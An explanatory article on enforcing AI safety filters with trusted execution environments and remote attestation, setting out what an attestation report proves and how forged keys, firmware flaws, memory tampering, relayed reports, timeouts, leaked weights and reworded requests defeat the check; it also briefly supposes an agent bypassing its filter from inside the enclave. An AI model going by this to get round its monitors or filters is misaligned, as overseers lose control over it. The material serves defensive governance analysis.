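# Remote attestation of AI enforcement code in trusted execution environments: what it guarantees and how side-channel, firmware and physical attacks void it

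## Why AI rules might be enforced inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. The operator can start it, stop it and send it inputs, but should be unable to read what is inside or change how it behaves. Remote attestation lets a TEE give an outsider evidence of the code it runs. The hardware signs a short statement, called the attestation report, and the outsider checks the signature and compares the contents with what they expected.

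Cloud companies sell TEEs mainly to customers who want to rent a computer without trusting the staff who run it. People who work on AI safety and regulation have become interested in using TEEs to show a regulator that a safety rule is in force on a machine the regulator does not control. If a TEE can show customers that nobody is reading their data, perhaps it can do this too. That inference depends on every one of a set of assumptions about chips, firmware, code and buildings, and researchers have shown that several of them can fail.

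### A filter on somebody else's machine

Suppose a company, the model developer, trains a language model and lets a second company, the host, run it. The host owns the servers and controls the software that manages them. The developer requires every user request to pass through a safety classifier, a smaller model that labels requests as acceptable or not, before the main model answers. The enforcement code consists of the classifier and the software that sends each request through it and blocks the ones it flags. The verifier is whoever wants to know that the enforcement code is running, and could be the developer, a regulator or a user.

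The host has reasons to turn the filter off, because it turns away paying customers and slows responses. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed Llama Guard 3, a common safety classifier, on an ordinary server without a TEE. It took about 0.42 seconds on average, compared with about two seconds to generate the response. A host might also want to use the model for work that the classifier would block.

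There is some evidence that hosts do not always run what they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of 17 "shadow" providers, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The audit found undisclosed model swaps, weaker capabilities, and safety behavior that differed from the official service. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider can cut its costs by answering a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the expensive one, and that users cannot detect this from any single response.

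Statistical tests can catch some model swaps. The *API-TAIL* method sends 200 requests and measures how surprising the answers would be if they came from the advertised model. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that swapped the model on one request in ten. A missing safety filter is harder to detect because, while a different model leaves traces in every answer it writes, only requests that the filter would have stopped could reveal its absence. A host could also leave the filter running for any account that looked like a tester's. Even for model swaps, passing a test is weak evidence that no swap occurred, and the audit of shadow providers treats a pass only as an absence of evidence of substitution.

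Regulators face a version of the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing AI systems before they go on sale, and calls for the authorities to provide written proof of what happened in them. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) note in *KNOX* that the law does not specify the technical means of producing this proof, when the company under test may be the party whose word is in doubt. Model developers face the problem whenever their models run outside their own facilities. NVIDIA has published a reference design for running proprietary models on a customer's own machines, where the customer is the host.

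Asking the host whether a program is running in a protected environment does not help. Mike Bursell, who directs an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, showed why in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He asked Phil, a man in the audience, to run a program for him in a protected environment. Phil would say yes, but Bursell wanted the protection because he did not trust Phil, so he had no reason to trust Phil's assurance that it was in place.

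Publishing everything for inspection would expose trade secrets and still not show which program the host had loaded. A zero-knowledge proof can establish mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model, but Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that producing one slows the model by several orders of magnitude. TEEs are attractive largely because they are fast enough for practical use.

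### What the host normally controls

An ordinary server runs software in layers, each of which depends on the ones that started before it. At power-on, code in the processor's read-only memory starts the firmware, low-level software that sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware also loads the microcode, the layer inside the processor that carries out instructions. It then starts a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system.

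Data centers usually also run a hypervisor, which is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with an operating system that works as if it had a computer to itself. Applications run inside the virtual machines and have the fewest privileges. In the example, the classifier and the main model are both applications, so they run on top of software layers that belong to the host.

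The hypervisor decides which physical memory each virtual machine gets, so on a normal server it can read and write all of that memory. The memory contains the threshold above which the enforcement code treats a request as dangerous. A host could raise that threshold so high that no request reaches it. It could also remove the filter from the stored copy of the software and restart the virtual machine, or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run them elsewhere without a filter.

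Adding software inside the virtual machine does not fix this. The host can also edit the memory of a program that checks whether the filter is intact. Encrypting the disk protects the files only until the machine needs them, because the key must then be in memory too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running AI models in TEEs, concludes that this kind of isolation has to come from hardware, since privileged software can disable or bypass software protections.

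### What the hardware adds

TEEs change the stack in a few specific ways.

The most basic protection is isolation, in which the processor itself restricts access to protected memory, whatever the hypervisor's privileges. AMD's version keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory and checks it when software tries to access that block. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that relies on AMD's chips, explains that these checks should stop a malicious hypervisor from corrupting a block, moving it, or replacing it with an old copy. The host can still cut the power or deny the virtual machine processor time. This is less of a problem for a safety filter that shares a TEE with the model, because stopping one also stops the other, so the model can't give unfiltered answers.

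Most current designs also encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips, using keys that stay inside the hardware. The hypervisor continues to allocate memory but sees only ciphertext there. However, it can still see which addresses the program uses and when, and this gives it a good deal of information.

Isolation and encryption are of little use to a verifier who cannot tell whether they are switched on, or what is running behind them. That takes two tools from cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. The TEE's measurement is a hash of the code and settings loaded into it. When a machine loads software in stages, the hardware folds each stage into a running value:

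new value = H(old value, H(next component))

Here H is the hash function. Changing any stage, or the order of the stages, changes the final value, and later software cannot reset it to an earlier value.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. Only the signer's private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A processor with a TEE contains a secret set at the factory. The manufacturer certifies signing keys derived from that secret, so an outsider can verify that a signed measurement came from a genuine chip.

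Jin and colleagues tested both tools on a system close to the running example, an AI agent whose developer claims to run a public safety filter. When they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement failed to match in all ten trials. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, the signature check failed in all 100 trials. These results show that the cryptography detects tampering with the files and documents, but the trials did not test attacks on the chip.

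So far the verifier can only detect a missing filter. The model developer can prevent the model from running without the filter by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to a TEE whose measurement matches the approved software, including the filter. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes releasing the key after attestation as the normal order. If the host removes the filter, the measurement changes and the host doesn't get the key it needs to run the model. This works only if the weights are secret, because the host could run a publicly downloadable model outside the TEE.

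### The main products

Intel's first widely used TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. Early versions offered little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine, and ordinary software runs in it with little or no change. However, it has a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, because a flaw in the protected operating system can also break the guarantee.

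| Product | What it protects | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program on an Intel processor | Intel, for the chip, its microcode and its keys |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine on an Intel processor | Intel, plus the makers of the operating system inside |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine on an AMD processor | AMD, including the firmware of its built-in security processor, plus the makers of the operating system inside |
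| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate, sealed virtual machine on Amazon's cloud | Amazon, which supplies the hypervisor and certifies the signing keys |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU mode | Data and models on the graphics processor (GPU), and their traffic to and from a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA, plus the maker of the main processor |

In every row the user must also either trust the authors of the code inside or inspect it.

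The Amazon row differs from the others because Amazon both vouches for the machine running Nitro Enclaves and operates it. A machine that Intel or AMD vouches for is usually operated by another company. Amazon's dual role suited Jin and colleagues, who distrusted an agent's developer but were willing to trust Amazon, the developer's cloud provider. It would not help someone who distrusted Amazon. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon built the Nitro system to keep its own operators out, promises this in its service terms, and has had a third party review the design. These are sensible reasons to trust Amazon, but a TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator.

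The table includes GPUs because large models do not run on ordinary processors. NVIDIA's confidential mode came to AI data centers with its H100 chip. According to Meta, the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that work on one model together. Meta's defense is partly that both are very fast, the memory sits inside the chip's package, and nobody sells equipment for tapping NVLink. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink across as many as eight GPUs. The company measured speeds of up to 98% of normal with the protection on, so slowdown is no longer much of an argument against using TEEs for AI, at least on recent hardware.

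### What AI services use TEEs for

Several of the largest consumer technology companies now run AI inside TEEs, nearly all of them for privacy. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but Meta also wants to offer AI summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp's Private Processing system therefore sends the messages to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with H100 GPUs attached, where Meta's staff should be unable to see them. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with Meta's AI assistant relies on the same system.

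Google's equivalent, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), handles personal data for features built on its Gemini models. It combines AMD's technology with a hardened version of Google's AI chips. For the first release, Google had an outside auditor review the design and published hashes of the software, but it put off letting outside experts inspect the attestation evidence more fully.

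Apple opened its Private Cloud Compute service in 2024 on its own chips. In June 2026 it began extending the service to Google's data centers, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company does not rely on these technologies alone to stop attacks from outside the confidential virtual machine, including side channels, which reveal a secret through a computation's effects, such as its timing. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and for the most sensitive components it wants evidence from at least two independent vendors. Businesses can rent similar equipment. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists Google Cloud's offerings, along with customers in banking and health care who want to process confidential records or pool them with other firms.

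Enforcing AI rules inside trusted execution environments is mostly still at the research stage. Jin and colleagues built a system that produces a signed proof that a given response came through a given filter, but it made responses about a third slower. KNOX, which runs on Intel TDX and an H100, lists the permitted actions for each task an AI agent receives, blocks any others, and keeps a signed record for regulators. This adds less than 1% to the time taken. KNOX is not designed to withstand physical attacks on the machine.

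Gloria Z argues that products built to protect privacy could be adapted to enforce AI rules with little change. They already contain the hard parts: attestation at scale, public logs of approved software, and client programs that refuse to connect if attestation fails. A company could add a safety classifier or an audit log to the measured software, and an inspector could then confirm that it was there without reading anybody's conversations. Companies would also build most of this for commercial reasons, so governments would not have to require it.

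The argument is sound for the technology, but the people involved have different incentives when the rules being enforced are AI rules. In a privacy product, the user's device checks the attestation report, and a false report would harm that user. WhatsApp on a user's phone, for example, will not send messages to a server that fails the check. A user who wants a forbidden answer has no such reason to check, and may be glad if the filter is gone, so someone else has to do the checking or the developer has to withhold the key. Google also counts the guards and locks at its data centers among the protections for its users' data, but these can't be relied on when the host is the party under suspicion, because the guards work for the host.

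## What an attestation report proves, premise by premise

An attestation report is short, about a kilobyte on AMD's processors, and contains a measurement, a list of version numbers and settings, and a signature. It contains no mention of a safety rule. A verifier who concludes from it that a host is filtering every request is making several additional assumptions, most of them about things not covered in the report.

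### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the host's server has an AMD processor, and the model developer will release the key to the encrypted weights only after a successful attestation. Before the server is turned on, the developer builds the software image that contains the enforcement code and calculates the measurement that a genuine chip should produce for it. Anyone who wants to confirm this measurement has to rebuild the image byte for byte, which is difficult. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) warn in their technical guide, *AMD SEV-SNP*, that a timestamp embedded in a program is enough to change the measurement.

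The host then launches the confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor hands over the image one page (a small block of memory) at a time, and for each page a security processor inside the chip updates the running hash that ends up as the measurement:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 384-bit output. Each page's address goes into the hash, so loading the same pages at different addresses also changes the measurement. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's own firmware, the kernel, a small starter file system, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover anything the virtual machine loads later from disk or the network.

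Once the virtual machine is running, the developer sends it a random number, which cryptographers call a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine forwards the number to the security processor and asks for a report. Each report has 64 bytes of space for data of the software's choosing, and the random number goes there. The security processor fills in the measurement, the platform's versions and its settings, and signs the whole document with the attestation key. The virtual machine sends the result to the developer, who has five things to check:

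- The signature must be valid under a key that a chain of certificates links to AMD's root key. The developer needs its own saved copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake one.
- The measurement must equal the value that the developer calculated.
- The firmware and microcode must be no older than the oldest versions the developer accepts.
- Debug mode must be off. It lets the host look into the protected memory, and turning it on leaves the measurement unchanged, so it needs its own check.
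- The random number must be the one the developer just sent. This shows that the chip signed the report after the developer sent the number, so the host can't be replaying an old report.

If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it over.

Intel TDX uses the same exchange. It also has four registers, described in *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), that software inside the virtual machine can add to while it runs. With these, the report can also cover the operating system and applications, provided each layer of software records the next before starting it.

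*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, approved it as an informational document, so nobody has to comply with it. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the host's server. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects, called reference values. The relying party uses the verifier's verdict to make a decision, such as whether to release a key. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign.

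In the example the developer is both verifier and relying party, but the roles can belong to different organizations. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to connect them. Under the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. Under the passport model, the attester obtains a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, uses both. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, customers of its AMD-based service examine the evidence with a program on their own computers. On Intel TDX, an Intel-run service examines the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes.

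For enforcing rules, who supplies the reference values matters more than which of these models is used. A host that supplied them could list an image with no filter as approved. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sees this conflict of interest in a public agency that keeps the list of approved software for its own AI system, and would prefer an independent body to keep it.

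### Where the signing keys sit

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secret, and Intel and AMD keep their signing keys in quite different places.

AMD's arrangement is the simpler one. The security processor is a small computer on the same chip as the main cores, with firmware of its own, and software on the main cores cannot read its internal state. Every chip also has a secret root seed in its fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that hold a value permanently. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that AMD meant only one program to have access to this seed: the unchangeable code with which the security processor starts. That code hashes the seed repeatedly and passes on only the result:

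seed for version n − 1 = H(seed for version n)

The chain begins with the root seed at version 255 and stops at the version number of the firmware being loaded, so newer firmware receives a value closer to the root. Firmware can calculate the values for older versions but not for newer ones, so someone who breaks into an old version does not get the keys of a newer one. The chip repeats this process for each layer of its firmware and for the microcode, then derives the attestation key from the results. AMD calls this key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, and it is unique to the chip and the combination of versions. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, which in turn certifies the chip's key.

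Some cloud companies would rather not reveal which chip a customer is using, so AMD offers them an alternative key derived from a seed that AMD holds for each company.

Intel has no separate processor for signing. Two of its own enclaves do the work on the main cores, and for a confidential virtual machine the chain runs as follows:

1. The processor produces a local report of the virtual machine's measurements and attaches an authentication code. Only the processor has the key for this code, so nobody outside the machine can check it.
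2. A program called the Quoting Enclave has the processor confirm the code, and then signs the report with the attestation key. The signed version is what Intel calls a quote.
3. The Quoting Enclave generated the attestation key itself, so an outsider has no reason yet to trust it. A second program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies it by signing its public half with the Provisioning Certification Key.
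4. Intel issues a certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key, and this certificate chains to Intel's root key.

SGX follows the same steps, except that the local report describes an enclave. Both products therefore depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave.

The Provisioning Certification Key comes from a root provisioning key inside the processor. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, a guide to a data-processing system that runs in SGX, notes that Intel keeps a copy of each root provisioning key. No program can read the root key directly. When an enclave requests a key, the processor derives it from the root key and the identity of whoever signed the enclave. If a host wrote an imitation of the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the processor would give the imitation a different key, for which Intel has issued no certificate. On servers with several processors, the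 Provisioning Certification Key comes instead from a set of keys that the processors share from the time of assembly, and someone has to register the server with Intel before it can get a certificate.

| Key | What it does | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Source of the Provisioning Certification Key | In the processor, with a copy at Intel |
| Intel Provisioning Certification Key | Certifies the attestation key | In the Provisioning Certification Enclave while in use |
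| Intel attestation key | Signs reports | In the Quoting Enclave |
| AMD root seed | Source of the attestation key | In fuses on the chip |
| AMD attestation key | Signs reports | In the security processor on the chip |

Where the signing keys are kept determines what an attacker has to break. Intel's are held in enclaves, whose working memory is stored in encrypted form in the server's ordinary memory chips. The keys therefore rely on the same protection they are used to certify, and a general method of extracting secrets from enclaves may also work on the two enclaves that hold them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, obtained a Provisioning Certification Key this way by watching the traffic to the memory chips. AMD's key should never leave the security processor, so it depends more on that processor's firmware, which Shen and Qin defeated on one generation of chips.

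### The argument in seven premises

*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) precisely describes an Intel quote as a statement that an enclave with a certain measurement was running on an authentic platform with certain characteristics, and that the enclave supplied certain data. Because the quote only establishes that this happened on some machine in the past, a verifier needs the following argument to draw conclusions about a particular machine in the present.

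1. Key secrecy: only genuine hardware can use the attestation key.
2. Honest measurement: the hardware and firmware report truthfully what the host loaded.
3. Complete measurement: the measurement covers everything that determines how the enforcement code behaves.
4. Run-time isolation: after launch, nobody outside can read or alter the code and its data.
5. Binding: the report is recent and comes from the machine that handles the request.

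If these five premises hold and the report passes the checks, then this code is running unaltered on the machine the verifier is dealing with. The conclusion that people in AI governance care about requires two more premises.

6. Correct code: the measured code, when run, applies the rule.
7. Coverage: all the work that the rule governs passes through attested machines.

Only then does it follow that the host is enforcing the rule.

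Each premise lets the verifier conclude more from the report. Key secrecy makes a valid signature evidence that a real chip signed the report. With honest measurement, the verifier can tell from the number in the report what the chip loaded, and with complete measurement, how the software will behave when it starts. Bicakci describes similar checks for an AI system that scores grant applications and stops at roughly this point, where passing them is evidence that the machine launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. Run-time isolation lets the verifier conclude that this is still true after launch, and binding that it is true of this particular machine.

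The step from "this code is running" to "the host is enforcing the rule" no longer concerns the hardware. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separate three doubts about an automated decision: whether the program reflects what its users intended, whether it is running on the inputs they think it is, and whether the output came from that program and those inputs. A TEE mainly addresses the last. Attestation proves that the developer's filter is running, even if that filter enforces the rule poorly.

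If any premise is false, the report is no longer a good reason to believe the filter is running, though an honest host might be running it anyway. All seven premises must be true together, so a verifier who is 95% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 70% sure of all seven. In practice they are not independent. For example, if run-time isolation fails in one of Intel's own enclaves on a server, key secrecy also fails for every verifier who accepts that server's reports.

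The report itself provides very little of the support for these premises. Its random number is evidence that it is recent, and its version numbers are some evidence about the firmware. Somebody has to read the source code to check whether the measurement is complete and the code is correct. Confidence in the chip comes from the manufacturer's record and from researchers' attempts to break it, and judging coverage requires information about the host's other computers.

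### What happens when one premise is false

The cases below are invented. In each one the report passes all five checks and only the named premise starts out false.

The key secrecy premise fails if the host extracts the attestation key from one of its servers. The host can then run a short script on an ordinary machine with no TEE and no filter. When the developer sends a random number, the script writes a report containing that number, the approved measurement and acceptable version numbers, and signs it with the extracted key. The developer then sends the encrypted key for the model weights, and the script decrypts that key.

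An attestation report is reliable only if the chip measured the same code it started. This condition can fail even when the attestation key is safe. Suppose a firmware flaw lets the host swap a page of memory just after the security processor has hashed it. The chip measures the approved image but starts a different one, in which the filter approves everything. The chip then signs the approved measurement with its genuine key.

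The measurement can be incomplete even if the chip has no flaw. For example, a developer might keep a classifier's weights on a disk outside the launch image because they take up several gigabytes. The host could then replace the file with a classifier that labels every request acceptable, and the measured code would load it and run exactly as written. A standard remedy is to put a hash of the disk's contents in the kernel's start-up options. The measurement then covers the hash, and the kernel rejects any disk block that does not match it.

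The remedy does not help when a design requires loading unmeasured material. In the system that Jin and colleagues built on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's hypervisor measures the filter and the program around it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards so that it can stay secret. They warn that an agent able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter, and suggest accepting only agents made of prompts, with no executable code.

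The run-time isolation premise fails if the host launches the right image with the right classifier but later gets past the memory protection. The host can then overwrite the filter's threshold so that the filter blocks nothing. An attack that can only read memory may be just as bad. If the host reads the key to the weights after the developer has released it, the host can run the model elsewhere without a filter, so the coverage premise fails.

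Suppose the chip and the software are sound and only binding fails. The host runs one compliant server but sends users' requests to another machine, which has no filter. When a verifier sends the unfiltered machine a random number, that machine forwards the number to the compliant server and relays the report back. The report is genuine, accurate and seconds old, but it describes the wrong machine. The usual defense is to put a fingerprint of the connection's encryption key in the report's 64 bytes of free space. AMD's firmware signs those bytes without interpreting them, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024), so the defense depends on the measured code putting the correct fingerprint there.

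A developer's mistake is enough to falsify the premise that the enforcement code is correct. Suppose that, to avoid slow responses, the developer lets a request through if the classifier hasn't returned a verdict within two seconds. The host can still limit the virtual machine's processor time, so it can slow the classifier until most requests time out and the model answers them unfiltered. The measurement still matches because the timeout rule was part of the approved code.

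Coverage can fail even when everything on the attested server works as the developer intended. Suppose the host also has a leaked copy of the weights and runs the model on a second server, without a filter, for customers who pay extra. No verifier requests a report from the second server, because no verifier knows it exists.

### Forged, false and outdated reports

Three of these cases are easy to confuse because in each one the verifier holds a report that passes verification, but no working filter is running. When key secrecy fails, the report is a forgery that no chip produced. When honest measurement fails, the chip produced the report, but its content is false. When run-time isolation fails, the report was true when the chip signed it but no longer is.

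In the other four cases the report is genuine and remains accurate, and the verifier's mistake is to infer too much from it.

Reading the report more carefully does not help with any of the three, because every check is a calculation on the report, the certificates and the verifier's random number. If a dishonest host can obtain the same bytes as an honest one, the checks give the same result for both.

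A forger who has the attestation key can produce a valid report outside the chip. A signature is calculated from the key and the message, and it doesn't reveal where the calculation happened. The forger copies each field from a genuine report, inserts the new random number and signs. Adding a field to record whether the signing took place inside a chip wouldn't help, because the forger could fill that in too.

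A report's content can be false even when a real chip signed it and its certificate is valid. The signature covers whatever values the firmware supplied, and flawed firmware can supply the approved values even when they are false. The verifier can reject firmware versions with known flaws, but only after someone has discovered the flaw and the manufacturer has fixed it.

An outdated report contains the same bytes that an honest host would have sent. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some risk of outdated evidence is unavoidable, because a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A verifier can only shorten the gap to one it will tolerate.

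Frequent attestation reports protect against replay and show that the virtual machine is still running, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Cohere's service requests a report with a new random number each time the customer's program fetches an encryption key, and Cohere describes the result as reflecting the environment's current state. The signature is new each time, but some of the data it covers is not. AMD's security processor takes the launch measurement once, while the virtual machine is starting, and repeats it in every later report. If the host overwrote the filter's threshold an hour ago, a new report would still contain the approved measurement. Intel's extra registers do change while the virtual machine runs, but only when software inside it adds something to them, which tampering from outside need not trigger.

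A verifier can sometimes learn more by comparing reports than by reading one. AMD's reports normally identify the chip, so it would look suspicious if a hundred servers' reports all identified the same one. This comparison would not catch a host that needed only one fake server.

The three failures also differ in how far the damage spreads. With one stolen attestation key, a host can produce reports for any number of machines, including machines with no TEE, and for any software. To exploit a flaw in the measuring firmware, the host needs a real machine with that flaw and has to repeat the exploit at each launch. A run-time attack may affect a single virtual machine until the next restart. New firmware can restore accurate measurement on the machines that install it, but a thief would still have the stolen key, so verifiers have to stop accepting that key.

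## Proving that a safety filter ran is not proving that the rule was kept

Suppose the hardware works perfectly: the attestation keys are secret, the chip measures correctly, outsiders cannot access the protected memory, and the report comes from the machine that answers the user. The verifier still needs to know that the measurement covers everything that affects the filter, and that the filter applies the rule when it runs. Both are questions about software, and researchers have studied them in working systems.

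### A signed proof that a filter ran

Jin and colleagues built the system closest to the running example. In it, a developer wants to keep an AI agent's workings private while proving that a public filter checks the agent. But users can only compare a measurement with code they can see.

The proposed solution is to measure only a public wrapper program, which contains the filter's code and settings, and to load the private agent afterwards. The wrapper cuts the agent off from the network and lets it reach a language model only through a relay that applies the filter to inputs, outputs and tool calls (the agent's requests to use other software).

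For each request, the wrapper asks for a new report and puts this value in the space for custom data:

d = H(request, response)

Besides checking the signature and the measurement, the user hashes the request and response and compares the result with d. If everything matches, the wrapper produced that response to that request. Anyone can read the wrapper's code and see that every response goes through the filter, so the user can conclude that the filter ran.

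Jin and colleagues tampered with the filter's code and the signed document, and also altered the response 100 times. The checks caught every attempt. None of the tests involved an agent trying to get around the filter from inside.

The enclave slowed each step by 25% to 38%. The time for a Llama Guard 3 check, for example, rose to 0.55 seconds. A second filter, a fact-checker called Loki that looks up claims on the web, took 16 seconds outside the enclave and 20 inside. Producing a report added about a tenth of a second, and verifying one took five milliseconds.

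The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small machine that could run the agent without a TEE. The server costs more mostly because an enclave has to hold its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The extra cost is only about $130 a month.

However, none of these figures includes running a large model inside a TEE. The enclave sent text over the internet to outside services, which ran both Llama Guard and the agent's language model, GPT-5.1. The measurement therefore covers the code that requests a verdict but not the classifier that returns it. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but users have to trust the service's claim about which model it runs. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust these services. In the running example, the classifier would have to run inside the TEE for the measurement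 to be complete.

Another gap appeared in a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, where the report committed only to the response. It showed that the filter had passed the response, but not which question the response answered. A developer could ask the agent something harmless, keep the signed "Yes, go ahead," and present it as the answer to a different question.

### A public filter can be studied

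A filter can make many mistakes even when there is valid proof that it ran on every request. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe items (recall 0.54), and about four in ten of the items it flagged were harmless (precision 0.59). Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

The errors on ToxicChat came from ordinary messages, and a person trying to get past the filter should succeed more often. The filter has to be public so that users can check its measurement, which means a dishonest developer can download it and privately test wordings until one gets through. Jin and colleagues raise this objection to their own system. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent finds a way past the filter, and the agent gives false advice but can still provide a valid proof with each response.

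They accept the objection and claim only that the system proves a filter ran. They warn against advertising this as proof of safety. They recommend that users accept proofs only for filters that researchers have tested and attacked thoroughly, and they expect most users to rely on the community's judgment about which filters those are.

This is a fair description of what the system does, but it should worry a regulator. A host that cannot remove the filter could study a copy and offer customers a tool that rewords their requests to get past it, and every attestation report would still be genuine. Attestation does make cheating harder, because deleting a filter is easy, while finding wordings that evade it takes work that the host may have to repeat whenever the developer updates the filter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 methods of governing AI models in use and found a similar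 limit. Fifteen of them use technology already on sale, but they are ready only against a cooperative deployer and users of low or medium capability.

The developer could instead keep the filter secret and publish only a hash of the classifier's weights. This would make the filter harder to evade, but outsiders could no longer test it, and they couldn't tell from the hash whether the classifier approves everything.

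### Attaching a test score to a secret model

There is a partial way around this. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to test a model that its owner will not share, using questions that the auditor will not share. The auditor has good reason to keep the questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. Since neither side trusts the other, they let a TEE run the test:

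1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the company first has a TEE make a smaller copy with less precise weights, which is known as quantization. The TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
2. A new TEE proves to both sides what software it is running. The company sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test, signs a statement linking the hashes of all three to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
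3. Another TEE serves users. It fetches the statement from the log and refuses to load a model with a different hash. With each answer it signs a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The prototype ran a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters in AWS Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Here is how it compared with two setups that had no TEE:

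| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | Toxic replies on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, quantized model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, quantized model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, more precise model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the enclave generated text more slowly than most people read. By the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They report 21.7 times for their prototype, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Most of the expense comes from running without a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves cannot use one. The researchers expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to have an overhead as low as five times.

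The company may test the smaller, quantized copy and then serve the original, relying on the signed link between them. That link proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the two versions scored 51.4% and 58.9% on the knowledge test, although other differences between the setups contributed to the gap.

A proof about a past test and a proof that a filter ran establish different things. A user of Schnabl and colleagues' system would know that an answer came from a model that gave toxic replies in 2.4% of test cases, but not whether this answer was toxic, because every answer carries the same score. A user of Jin and colleagues' system would know that the filter had passed this particular answer, but not how often the filter is wrong. The attested test is the relevant evidence for a rule that only models with a certain score may go into service.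 But a good score for the main model is no evidence that every request passes through a classifier, as the rule in the running example requires.

The two could be combined if an auditor tested the secret classifier in a TEE and published its miss rate, and each report then showed that this classifier had checked the request. The miss rate would still be an average over the auditor's questions, so it would be a poor guide to how the classifier handles people trying to evade it.

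More generally, a TEE can sign statements about how a model was made or tested, which researchers call property attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a property as a meaningful relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. One example is that fine-tuning this model on that dataset produced this classifier. The system covers data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and chat sessions.

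Large datasets make this difficult. They don't fit in protected memory, so they sit on a disk that the host controls, and training programs read records from them in random order. If the TEE hashes the whole file first, the host could alter a record afterward. If the TEE instead hashes the records as they arrive, the result normally depends on their order. PAL\*M hashes each record as it enters the TEE and combines the hashes with a function that gives the same result in any order.

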